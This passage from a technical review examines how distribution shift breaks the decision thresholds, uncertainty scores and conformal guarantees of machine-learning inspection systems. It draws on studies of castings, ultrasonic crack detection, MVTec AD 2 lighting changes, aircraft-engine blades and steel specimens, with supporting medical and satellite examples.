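A statistical guarantee for a threshold holds only if future items come from the same source as the calibration set. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) set thresholds with such a guarantee for a classifier of everyday photographs. With 1,000 calibration images, entropy as the score and an error limit of 5%, the classifier decided 85% of new images and got 2% of those wrong. The study used no shifted images, and Gogulapati says the guarantee does not extend to arbitrary shift.

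Conditions in factories change all the time. *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments* (Jourdan, Sen and colleagues, 2021) lists worn tools, new materials, changes earlier in the process, differences between operators, temperature, humidity and ageing sensors. The effect of such a change on a fixed threshold depends on what has changed.

### Familiar parts in different proportions

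In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer does not. Suppose a foundry's inspection system misses 1% of the defective thin castings and 6% of the defective thick ones. The escape rate was 2% during calibration, when 80% of the defective castings were thin. If 80% are now thick, the rate rises to 5%, even though the system treats each casting as before. The automation rate may change too, if thick castings tend to get more uncertain scores.

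### Parts beyond the known range

A new product may be thicker than any casting in the calibration set. The calibration data then do not show how large the model's errors are at that thickness, or what uncertainty scores they get. A neural network may continue a trend it learned on thinner castings, while a decision tree gives the same answer as for the thickest castings it was trained on. The threshold still works if the uncertainty score happens to rise with the errors, but the calibration data cannot show whether it will.

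### The same signal from a different flaw

A worn probe or a new alloy can change the relation between a flaw and its signal. Suppose an ultrasonic signal averages 10 units per millimetre of crack depth, with a random scatter of 3 units, and the system reports a crack when the signal exceeds 20. A 2.5 mm crack gives an average signal of 25, so its probability of detection is about 95%. If wear weakens all signals by a fifth, the average falls to 20 and the probability of detection falls to 50%.

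A signal of 20 units is not unusual, because 2 mm cracks often produced it when the probe was new. A model that estimates depth would therefore report a 2.5 mm crack as 2 mm, probably with its usual confidence. No score computed from the signal alone can reliably detect this kind of shift.

### More defects of the same kind

In the factory described earlier, 1% of 10,000 parts were defective, and the system accepted 80% of the sound parts and 2% of the defective ones. Suppose 5% are now defective, with the same kinds of defect:

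| | Sound | Defective | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted automatically | 7,600 | 10 | 7,610 |
| Referred to an inspector | 1,900 | 490 | 2,390 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The model and threshold are unchanged and the escape rate is still 2%, but 10 of the 7,610 accepted parts are defective, so the residual defect rate has risen from 0.025% to 0.13%. A guaranteed limit on errors among accepted parts does not hold after this shift. Guaranteed limits on escapes and false calls still hold, because the first was set using only defective parts and the second using only sound parts.

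The change also makes the model's probabilities wrong. If they were calibrated when 1% of parts were defective, the true odds of a defect are now about 5.2 times the stated odds, so a part with a stated probability of 0.001 has a true probability of about 0.005. If a review costs 5 and an escape costs 5,000, Chow's rule accepts parts with a true probability below 0.001, so the factory would have to lower its limit on the stated probability to about 0.0002.

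A medical study shows how large the effect can be. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) built a system that suggests a biopsy, no biopsy or review by a radiologist. They calculated that, if its error rates for benign and malignant nodules stayed fixed, the share of "no biopsy" suggestions that were wrong would rise from 0.05% when 5% of nodules are malignant to 2.07% when 70% are.

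These calculations assume that the additional defects look like the old ones. A worn tool may well produce defects that are differently shaped and not just more numerous, in which case the escape rate changes too.

### A new type of defect

A classifier without an "unknown" output has to give a new type of defect one of its existing labels. An inspector may still see the part if the classifier labels it as a known defect, but the part passes inspection if the classifier labels it "sound" with high confidence.

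*VX-One* (2026), a study of security monitoring, tested this by leaving one family of events out of training at a time. In five of seven tests on one dataset, the median confidence on the unfamiliar events was at least 0.999, although every answer had to be wrong. A fixed threshold referred almost none of them, and the classifier mostly labelled them as benign. Using the margin instead of confidence did not help, because the margins were also close to 1. The threshold did work for the models in the study that were less overconfident.

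### Misplaced thresholds and confident mistakes

A threshold can fail because the scores have risen and it is now too low. It can also fail because the model is confident about its mistakes, in which case moving the threshold helps little. Two medical studies illustrate the difference.

The thyroid system uses five networks and refers an image if they disagree too much or if the probability of cancer is intermediate. It referred 31% of 5,000 images from the dataset used to develop it. When Sadib and colleagues applied it with the same thresholds to 614 images from a second dataset, it referred 84%. The thresholds were far too strict to save radiologists much time on the new images. Resetting them could probably recover some of the automation, but not all of it, because the model was also worse at telling benign from malignant nodules in the second dataset, where its AUROC fell from 0.94 to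 0.79.

In the second study, *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) trained a classifier to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a specialist from photographs of the retina. On 366 images from the original dataset, the classifier missed three cases, and referring the 20% of images with the highest entropy caught all three. On 1,878 images from another dataset, it missed 616 of 844 cases, and referring the most uncertain 20% of images still left 519 missed.

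That referral caught 97 of the 616 missed cases (16%), while referring 20% of the images at random would have caught about 123. No choice of threshold can fix an entropy score that finds missed cases less well than chance. Lowering the probability needed to call an image diseased did not solve the problem either. At the lowest setting tested, the classifier missed only 10 cases but flagged 98% of the healthy eyes.

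Referral could work on the new images. When Mardhani trained a different kind of classifier on the second dataset, referring the most uncertain 20% cut the missed cases from 129 to 72.

### Seven engineering predictions under shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on measurements. It compares 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Every task requires a model to predict a physical quantity and give an interval for it, as in measuring a pipe wall, although none of the datasets concerns flaw detection.

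The team tested each method with no shift, a soft shift and a hard shift. With no shift, they split the data at random. Under soft shift, the training and test data generally covered the same range in different proportions. Under hard shift, they tested the models on conditions with little or no representation in the training data:

| Quantity predicted | Training data | Test data under hard shift |
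|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old |
| Heating needs of buildings | Up to 25% glazing | 40% glazing |
| Power plant output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Drag on yacht hulls | Lower speeds | Higher speeds |
| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Remaining life of jet engines | Compressor faults | Compressor and fan faults |
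| Carbon monoxide in street air | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

The first five are extrapolations. In the last two, most of the sensor readings resemble the training data, but their relation to the quantity being predicted has changed.

All the methods aimed to give intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. They included several described earlier, such as dropout, a five-network ensemble and split conformal prediction. Gaussian processes are statistical models whose intervals usually widen away from the training data. Quantile methods predict the two ends of an interval directly. The conformal versions of both adjust the intervals with a calibration set. The table gives average interval coverage over the seven datasets, and the average width of the intervals under hard shift as a share of the full range of true values:

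| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
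| Boosted-tree quantiles | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile neural network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantiles | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal quantiles | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88* | 0.36 |

*Only for the minority of items on which the method gave an interval.

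Without shift, the intervals from the four conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval had average coverage between 40% and 75%, so an engineer relying on a "95%" interval would have been wrong 25% to 60% of the time on average, depending on the method.

The soft-shift averages look fairly reassuring, but coverage was lower in some parts of the test data. When the team divided the data into groups, such as bands of age or speed, coverage in the worst group was typically 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. The ensemble's coverage was 0.81 in the worst group and 0.91 on average. On three datasets, the groups were bands of the variable that had shifted, so the worst results came from the items least like the training data.

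Extrapolation reduced coverage far more than a changed relation did, to an average of 0.46 compared with 0.81. This comparison depends on how large the changes happened to be. The typical prediction error grew by a factor of only 1.4 for the power plant and the jet engines, but 70 for the yachts. Across methods and datasets, coverage tended to fall more where errors grew more (rank correlation 0.74).

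For the air sensor, the intervals of the four methods examined month by month contained the true value 93 to 97% of the time on held-out data from before December. From December to March, the Gaussian process's intervals contained it between 69 and 74% of the time. The drop came with the winter, so tests on the earlier months could not have revealed it.

Splitting the data badly can break a coverage guarantee even without distribution shift. The jet-engine data contain many readings from each engine. When Lawal and colleagues put some readings from an engine in the training set and others in the calibration set, interval coverage on new engines fell by up to 6 percentage points, and by up to 12 in the worst group. Coverage fell because the model's errors were smaller on engines it had trained on than on new ones. A factory with several photographs of each part would face the same problem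 if it divided them between the two sets.

### Why the intervals failed

Lawal and colleagues identified three causes. The first is that tree-based models cannot extrapolate. A decision tree applies a series of tests such as "is glazing above 20%?", and its prediction stays the same beyond the last dividing point. For buildings with 40% glazing, the quantile forest predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value it had learned for 25%. The true average was 25.4. The forest's interval also stayed the same, and contained the true value only 2% of the time. Conformal calibration barely helped, because it adjusted the interval using errors at familiar glazing levels.

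With Gaussian processes, the problem was choosing the kernel, a setting that determines how fast the intervals widen away from the training data. The training data contain no information about the right choice. With the default kernel, the intervals for turbine wear contained every true value but were twice as wide as the full range of values. After tuning, they were narrower and contained 80% of the true values. Tuning lowered the conformal version's coverage from 100% to 54% on the turbine data, but the same kind of tuning raised it from 25% to 72% on the heating data.

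The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets. But they did not widen enough, and only 60% contained the true value. In principle, someone with labelled data from the new conditions could correct this by multiplying all the widths by one number, though the study did not test that. Rescaling would not give split conformal prediction a useful ranking, because its intervals all have the same width.

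Tuning a method on the original data did not reliably improve it under hard shift. The researchers measured the rank correlation between how much tuning improved results on validation data and how much it improved them on test data. The correlation was 0.33 without shift, 0.40 under soft shift and 0.04 under hard shift. Under hard shift, the tuned version beat the default settings 49% of the time. With only seven datasets, the study also found no method reliably better than the others. A factory that picks the method with the best results on its existing parts therefore has little reason to expect that method to be the best on a very different product.

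### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction was designed for covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, introduced the method, which gives more influence to the calibration items that are most common in the new data. It works as follows:

1. Give each calibration item a weight equal to how common such items are in the new data divided by how common they were in the calibration data.
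2. Give the new item a weight in the same way, and treat its own score as infinitely high.
3. Divide all the weights by their total.
4. Sort the scores and let *q* be the lowest one at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.

The interval then extends to *q*, as in ordinary conformal prediction, where all the weights are equal.

Suppose the foundry has 100 calibration castings, 80 thin and 20 thick, and production is now 20% thin and 80% thick. Each thin casting gets a weight of 0.25 and each thick one a weight of 4, for a total of 100. A new thick casting adds a weight of 4, which is 3.8% of the new total of 104. The calibration castings account for the other 96.2%, so a 95% interval is possible.

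Now suppose that one of the 100 calibration castings was thick but half of production is. That casting gets a weight of 50, and the other 99 share a weight of 50. A new thick casting also has a weight of 50, which is a third of the new total of 150. The calibration scores hold the other two-thirds, which is less than the required 95%, so *q* is infinite. The resulting interval is infinitely wide and useless as a measurement, so the casting should be referred.

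Unequal weights also make a calibration set less informative. A common estimate of its effective size is

(Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of item *i*. In the first foundry example this is 100²/325, so the 100 castings are worth about 31. Like ordinary conformal prediction, the method guarantees coverage only on average. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) studies guarantees for a single calibration set. It gives an example in which nearly all items have a weight of about 1 but a small group has a weight of 21. A guarantee based on the largest weight would treat the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller.

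The method works well when its assumptions hold. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for intervals that contained 90% of the true values. Ordinary conformal intervals contained 90.2% without shift and 82.2% with it. With the correct weights, the intervals contained 90.8% under shift, although the results varied more between trials.

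In practice, nobody knows the correct weights. Lawal and colleagues estimated them by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which requires new data but no new labels. Under hard shift, the method gave an infinite interval for 85% of items on average:

| Dataset | Items without a finite interval | Coverage on the rest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Concrete | 97% | 0.67 |
| Heating | 100% | – |
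| Power plant | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yachts | 100% | – |
| Ship turbine | 100% | – |
| Jet engines | 37% | 0.97 |
| Air sensor | 68% | 0.95 |

On the five extrapolation datasets, the calibration set had no items like the new ones. The correct weight of a new item is then unbounded, and no method that learns only from the old data can guarantee a finite interval. Abstaining was the right response, though it saved almost no work. The method still returned intervals for about eight concrete samples per run when it should have abstained.

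The method also abstained under soft shift, where the old and new data overlapped. On the yacht data, the effective size of the calibration set was seven, and the method gave no finite interval for 76% of items. It abstained because the calibration sets were too small after weighting, not because the weights were poorly estimated. On the six datasets where the researchers could calculate the exact weights from the inputs, using them increased abstention slightly, from 26% to 28%.

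The method cannot detect a changed relation between signal and target, because its weights depend only on the inputs. If a worn probe makes a 2.5 mm crack look like a 2 mm one, the classifier finds plenty of similar signals in the old data and gives the new one an ordinary weight. Reweighting the old errors does not help, because the errors at that signal have changed. The intervals that the method did give for the jet engines and the air sensor were accurate, but nothing guaranteed this.

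A similar correction applies when the defect frequency changes, provided that the defects themselves look the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that each calibration part is then weighted by the change in how common its class is. In the factory where defects rose from 1% to 5%, a defective calibration part would get a weight of 5 and a sound one a weight of about 0.96. The factory would need to know the new frequency to calculate these weights.

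### Confidence under cloud

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, August 2026) directly measured the benefit of referral in classifying satellite images. The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. The sensor noise and blur have close parallels in factory cameras.

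Average accuracy on four datasets fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Confidence fell much less, so almost every model became overconfident. On clean images, referring the 10% of images with the least confident answers made the remaining answers more accurate, but this gain shrank towards zero as the images got worse. It fell slightly below zero for one model under cloud and three under sensor noise, so referring random images would have worked better for these models under those conditions.

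Part of this decline follows arithmetically from the model's lower accuracy. If a model is right on 15% of images, accuracy on the images it keeps would rise only to 15/90, or 16.7%, even if the 10% referred were all ones it got wrong. That is a gain of less than 2 percentage points. At 84% accuracy, the same calculation allows a gain of up to 9 points. The scores also got worse. A separate measure of how far they fall short of a perfect ranking rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under moderate cloud.

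Common corrections helped little overall. After temperature scaling fitted on clean images, the encoders developed for satellite images still had an average calibration error of 0.40 under moderate cloud. Ensembles of five classifiers reduced the error for most encoders, but much of it remained, and in some cases the ensembles made it worse. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

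The researchers suggest a possible reason for the overconfidence. The satellite encoders' features changed relatively little when cloud or noise covered the image, even though they lost as much useful information as other encoders' features. A classifier that receives nearly the same features is likely to remain about as confident. This resembles the feature collapse that Pyle tried to prevent in ultrasonic networks. The evidence is only a correlation, and one encoder with stable features was the least overconfident of all.

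The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under moderate cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07). The corruptions were artificial and the encoders were not retrained for the task, so models adapted to real factory images might do better.

### When ensembles still rank errors

The general pattern was already known. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. It used images, text and data on clicks on online advertisements, and the photographs were distorted in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images, but its calibration error rose sharply on distorted ones. On the advertising data, it made the probabilities worse than leaving them uncorrected.

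Ensembles performed best under shift on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on shifted text than on familiar text, and a referral threshold depends on that difference. They were also more accurate than the other methods on confident answers.

Jourdan and colleagues found something similar in real sensor data. They trained models to identify gases using data from the first 10 months of a 36-month experiment, then tested them on data from the remaining 26 months, as the sensors aged. All the models became much less accurate and less well calibrated. The random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, stayed the best calibrated, and its confidence fell along with its accuracy. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore have referred more items as the model got worse.

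Forests were among the methods that failed completely on the yachts and the heavily glazed buildings, so their success here doesn't carry over to every shift. Neural-network ensembles are not dependable either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested them on data about connected items, such as members of a social network, and found that they did little better than a single model, with or without shift.

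An ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members disagree. In the engineering benchmark, the five networks were trained separately on the raw measurements and could extend a trend in different directions. In the satellite study, the five classifiers shared an encoder, so if cloud left the encoder's features almost unchanged, all five received the same misleading information. Pyle's 60 ultrasonic networks were separate but had all been trained on one inaccurate simulation, which is why their uncertainty estimates were too low for their errors on the 5 mm cracks.

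## Tests of shift on inspection images and ultrasonic data

Most tests of shift on inspection data measure how well a model ranks defective items above sound ones, usually with the AUROC. A model can still rank items well after a shift when its old threshold no longer works. If a new lamp added 10 points to every anomaly score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a system using the threshold set under the old lamp might report every sound part as defective. Some studies choose a threshold and count the resulting mistakes. To test referral, a study would also have to show which items the system would have sent to an inspector and whether the mistakes were among them.

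Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, found an effect similar to the lamp example. They added noise or blur to images of parts, or changed the contrast or brightness. A detector that compares images with stored examples then gave higher anomaly scores overall, but the increase varied from one patch of an image to another. At a fixed threshold, a general rise in scores leads to false calls, and an uneven rise can also make the ranking by score less accurate. They report only AUROC, which does not give the number of extra false calls.

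### New lighting in MVTec AD 2

The best evidence on lighting comes from the MVTec AD 2 dataset. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* because detectors scored almost perfectly on older benchmarks such as MVTec AD. It contains more than 8,000 photographs of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. The training images show only items without defects, under regular lighting.

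The first of the two private test sets uses regular lighting. The second shows the same scenes, with lighting chosen at random for each picture from four to six conditions, such as underexposure, overexposure or an extra light source. MVTec, the company behind the dataset, keeps the correct answers secret, and developers send their results to its server for scoring.

Because the scenes are the same, any difference between the two scores is mostly due to lighting. The difference probably understates the effect of unfamiliar lighting, since some images in the mixed set have regular lighting.

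Comparisons between benchmarks are much harder to interpret. PatchCore, a detector that compares patches of an image with stored patches from defect-free items, has an AUROC of 0.991 on MVTec AD and 0.710 on AeBAD-S, a set of aircraft-engine blade photographs taken under changing conditions. In *SPARC*, a paper about recalibrating detectors with a few new images, Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) point out that such gaps reflect differences in products, defects, image geometry and general difficulty as well as shift.

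When a detector does worse on a new dataset, most of the gap can come from the new products being harder to inspect. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, tested a detector that reconstructs how an image would look without defects and gives a high score to anything it can't reconstruct. Its AUROC was 0.997 on MVTec AD and 0.634 on the public test images of MVTec AD 2. On the public images with regular lighting alone, its AUROC was 0.682, so it did badly on the new products even without a change in lighting.

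Lighting had a smaller effect. Underexposure lowered the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.642, and overexposure raised it slightly to 0.693. The effect of other lighting changes depended on how many typical patterns the detector was set to extract from each image. In two conditions, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.03 with the default of six patterns and by 0.05 to 0.07 with one. These comparisons are rough because each condition had only 4 to 12 defect-free images per product.

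Four of the lighting conditions cover all eight products, and the default detector's AUROC was higher in each of them than the 0.634 for all the images together. This may be because a change in lighting raises or lowers the scores of sound and defective images together. The ranking within each condition could then stay much the same, while a sound image in one light scored higher than a defective image in another. A single threshold for all the lighting conditions would then work less well, even if the detector ranked images well within each condition.

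### Thresholds in the 2025 and 2026 challenges

A challenge held in 2025 required entrants to turn their anomaly scores into decisions. In *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), the organizers explain that they judged entries by F1 score at the level of pixels. If *P* is the share of marked pixels that are defective and *R* is the share of defective pixels that the system marks, then

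F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The table gives average F1 scores over the eight products on the private test sets. The first three methods are older detectors that the organizers used for comparison.

| Method | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| SuperAD (fourth in 2025) | 47.8% | 43.2% | 10% |
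| RoBiS (second in 2025) | 51.0% | 46.5% | 9% |
| ISVL (first in 2025) | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| SuperADD (2026 entry) | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |

The challenge entries did far better than the older detectors and lost much less of their performance under mixed lighting than EfficientAD and MSFlow did. PatchCore's drop was also small, but its performance was very low to begin with.

PatchCore's F1 score was low even though it ranked pixels fairly well. AU-PRO measures how much of each defect the scores pick out, averaged over a range of thresholds. Under regular lighting, PatchCore's and EfficientAD's AU-PRO values were within about two percentage points of each other at both image sizes tested, but EfficientAD's F1 score was four times as high. A badly placed threshold most likely explains PatchCore's low F1 score.

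The entrants chose their thresholds in different ways. *SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the thresholds that gave the best F1 scores on the labelled public test images. Those images include defects and changed lighting, so the choice relied on information that a factory would not have when it started making a new product.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RoBiS*, set a separate threshold for each image at the average of its pixel scores plus three standard deviations, and used a second method to add fainter defects. If new lighting raised every score in an image by the same amount, the first threshold would rise equally and the same pixels would stay marked. But such a threshold can mark pixels even in a flawless image, about one in 740 if the scores followed a normal distribution. The team also used a larger network to refine the outlines under regular lighting than under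 mixed lighting, so the lighting may not have caused all of the drop.

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a factory's fixed threshold. The team set aside an eighth of the defect-free training images and found the score below which 95% of their pixels fell. They multiplied this score by 1.3 to 1.5, a range that had worked well in their experiments, and used the result as the threshold under every kind of lighting.

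The average F1 score fell by only 3.1 points under mixed lighting, but the loss was very uneven:

| Product | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cans | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Wall plugs | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| Fabric | 88.5% | 86.1% |
| Walnuts | 70.9% | 68.8% |
| Vials | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Fruit jelly | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| Sheet metal | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Rice | 73.8% | 74.3% |

Cans and wall plugs account for nearly four-fifths of the total loss. The detector was already poor at finding defects on cans, and under mixed lighting it could find almost no defective pixels without also marking far more sound pixels as defective.

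Difficulty can also vary widely within one dataset. The same system scored 79.2% on the public wall-plug images, which include changed lighting, but only 26.4% on the private ones under regular lighting. Roming and colleagues attribute the difference to subtler defects in the private set.

As with the steel images described earlier, pixel scores are a poor guide to whether a defective item passes inspection. Two of the 2025 teams also give F1 scores for whole images, and these did not fall under mixed lighting. RoBiS went from 79.6% to 79.9%, and SuperAD rose from 70.2% to 74.4%.

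A steady F1 score near 80% could hide a large increase in false calls, because F1 combines escapes and false calls in a single number. In the public test set, each product has 15 defective images and 4 to 12 sound ones in each lighting condition, so a system that reported every image as defective would score between 71% and 88%. To judge either system, a factory would need its escape rate and false-call rate separately, under both kinds of lighting.

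### Thresholds that fail without new lighting

A threshold can fail as soon as a detector is used on new images, even if the lighting hasn't changed. *The Threshold Paradox* (Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi, 2026) compared two ways of setting a threshold on the original MVTec AD images. With a threshold chosen using the labelled test images, the Dinomaly detector classified 98% of them correctly. When the threshold was based only on defect-free training images, the detector found essentially every defect, but its accuracy fell to 79%.

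Of the 1,725 test images, 1,258 are defective and 467 are sound. Since the detector missed almost no defective images, its 79% accuracy means it reported more than three-quarters of the sound images as defective. The team had aimed for a threshold that 97.5% of sound images would score below.

The detector gave training images lower scores than new sound images. PatchCore had the same problem because it scores an image by its distance from stored examples, which come from the training images. A modified version of Dinomaly, which gave similar scores to training images and new sound ones, kept an accuracy of 95% with a threshold set from training images.

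Cools and colleagues also tested a shift in the defects by setting thresholds using some types of defect and then applying them to all types. For tiles, the detector missed 28 of 30 defects when the team left out two kinds of surface damage, but none when the team included them. For bottles, it missed five defects when the team left out contamination. The detector was the same each time, so these misses came from where the threshold was set.

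Having too few examples of defects caused similar problems. When the team set the threshold for screws using only 10% of the defective examples, the system missed 58 of the 119 defective screws. A factory that has just started collecting examples of defects is in a similar position.

### Aircraft-engine blades

AeBAD tests more than lighting. Its makers photographed aircraft-engine blades and then really changed the background, lighting and camera angle, instead of editing the pictures. Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, compared eight detectors on blades with and without these changes. They also took images of other parts from three datasets and altered them with noise, blur, distorted perspective, changed colours and artificial shadows. The table gives the AUROC:

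| Detector | Blades, unchanged | Blades, changed | Other parts, original | Other parts, altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PatchCore | 0.719 | 0.703 | 0.916 | 0.744 |
| RD4AD | 0.807 | 0.770 | 0.907 | 0.486 |
| MMR | 0.848 | 0.818 | 0.912 | 0.652 |
| CSFlow | 0.637 | 0.563 | 0.879 | 0.594 |
| MSFlow | 0.622 | 0.507 | 0.879 | 0.536 |
| SimpleNet | 0.604 | 0.521 | 0.807 | 0.565 |
| DRAEM | 0.596 | 0.548 | 0.776 | 0.524 |
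| GLASS | 0.727 | 0.556 | 0.863 | 0.559 |

PatchCore's AUROC on blades fell by less than 0.02 when the conditions changed. That is far smaller than the gap of 0.28 between its published results on MVTec AD and AeBAD-S, although the two studies used different set-ups. Most of that gap seems to come from the blades being difficult to inspect. GLASS's AUROC fell much more, by 0.171, and under changed conditions it ranked blades only slightly better than chance.

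Artificial changes were a poor substitute for real ones. RD4AD had the largest loss on the altered images but the third-smallest on the blades. The artificial changes also caused a larger average loss, 0.285 compared with 0.072 for the real ones. This may be because Baitieva and colleagues made the artificial changes so strong, and because the detectors started with higher scores on the other parts.

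The blade results are averages over the three kinds of change, so they do not show which was worst. Han and colleagues describe the degradation from a changed viewpoint as substantial, which is plausible because a new camera angle changes a part's shape in the image as well as its brightness.

These results all concern ranking. For other datasets, Baitieva and colleagues report the share of sound parts a system could accept if it let through 2% of the defective ones, which is much closer to an automation rate. That share was 80% in the factory with 10,000 parts described earlier. On one real production dataset, none of the eight detectors exceeded about 28%. PatchCore had the best AUROC there, 0.880, but could accept only 16.5% of the sound parts.

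Their comparison of changed and unchanged conditions does not include this figure. The figure also depends on using the test labels to find the right threshold afterwards, so it would show how much inspection a factory could still automate after resetting its threshold, but not how many defects the old threshold would miss.

### From one steel specimen to another

In ultrasonic inspection, a model may have to work on a different piece of metal from the one used to train it. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested this for the US nuclear regulator. They presented the results in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, June 2025), which also covers a commercial inspection tool.

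The team trained a network to recognize flaws using data from specimen A, a stainless steel plate with four nearly identical saw cuts. Each was about 101 mm long and 30% of the plate's thickness deep. They then tested it on specimen C, a section of stainless steel pipe with three cracks caused by thermal fatigue:

| | Flawed samples | Sound samples | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Network reports a flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
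| Network reports no flaw | 128 | 352 | 480 |
| Total | 128 | 352 | 480 |

The network called all 480 samples sound. Its accuracy of 73% (352/480) was therefore just the share of samples that were sound, and it detected none of the 128 flawed ones. Accepting every sample it called sound would have let through as many flawed samples as not inspecting the pipe at all.

A network trained on the same data, from specimen A, worked well on specimen D, another section of stainless steel pipe, with three fatigue cracks and four saw cuts. It found 262 of 270 flawed samples and made no false calls on 327 sound ones, an accuracy of 98.7%.

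A second network, trained on specimen A to detect anomalies, found 268 of 269 flawed samples in D but also reported flaws in 183 of the 327 sound ones. These false calls would have made a lot of work for inspectors, and they reduced the network's accuracy to 69%, lower than that of the network that found no flaws in specimen C.

Training on data with saw cuts but no cracks probably does not fully explain the failure on specimen C. Cracks make up about 30% of the total flaw length in specimen D, and the first network missed only eight samples there, so it probably recognized most of the cracks. The move from a plate to a pipe is not enough to explain the failure either, since C and D are both pipes. In C, one crack was small, one ran along an edge and one lay inside the weld, any of which could have changed the signal.

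Elen and colleagues conclude that models need varied training data. When they added shifted, amplified, filtered or noisier copies to the training set, the AUROC of their anomaly detectors rose from about 0.6–0.98 to 0.97–0.999. This is a large improvement in ranking, but a factory would still need a threshold that works on the next specimen.

The evidence is also weaker than the sample counts make it look, because the 128 flawed samples in C came from only three cracks and the 270 in D from seven flaws. The results show that a transfer can fail completely or work very well, but not how often either happens.

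*Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals* (Miorelli, Bannouf and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same conference, used a better design for that question. The researchers trained models on about 500 labelled samples from one of four weld specimens, tested them on the other three, and repeated this with each specimen in turn, giving 12 pairs of training and test specimens. The study's summary reports "good generalization performance" in classification, but it gives no error rates and does not mention a referral rule.

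Miorelli and colleagues compared several kinds of model and chose among them automatically by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the data to test models trained on the rest. If the held-back data come from the same specimen as the training data, the chosen model may not be the best one for another weld. Lawal and colleagues also found this problem in their engineering benchmark.

### Failures without uncertainty scores

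These studies used different measures and changes of different sizes, so their results can't give a strict order of harm. The worst failures nevertheless came from new specimens and new types of defect, not from new lighting:

| Change | Effect on ranking | Effect on decisions | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lighting | AUROC down 0.04 when underexposed (INP-Former) | Average pixel F1 down 3.1 points (SuperADD) | Not tested |
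| New background, light or viewpoint | AUROC down 0.02 to 0.17 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Artificial noise, blur and distortion | AUROC down 0.17 to 0.42 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Defect types left out when setting the threshold | Not tested | Up to 28 of 30 defects missed | Not tested |
| New steel specimen | Not reported | 128 of 128 flawed samples missed in one, 8 of 270 in another | Not tested |

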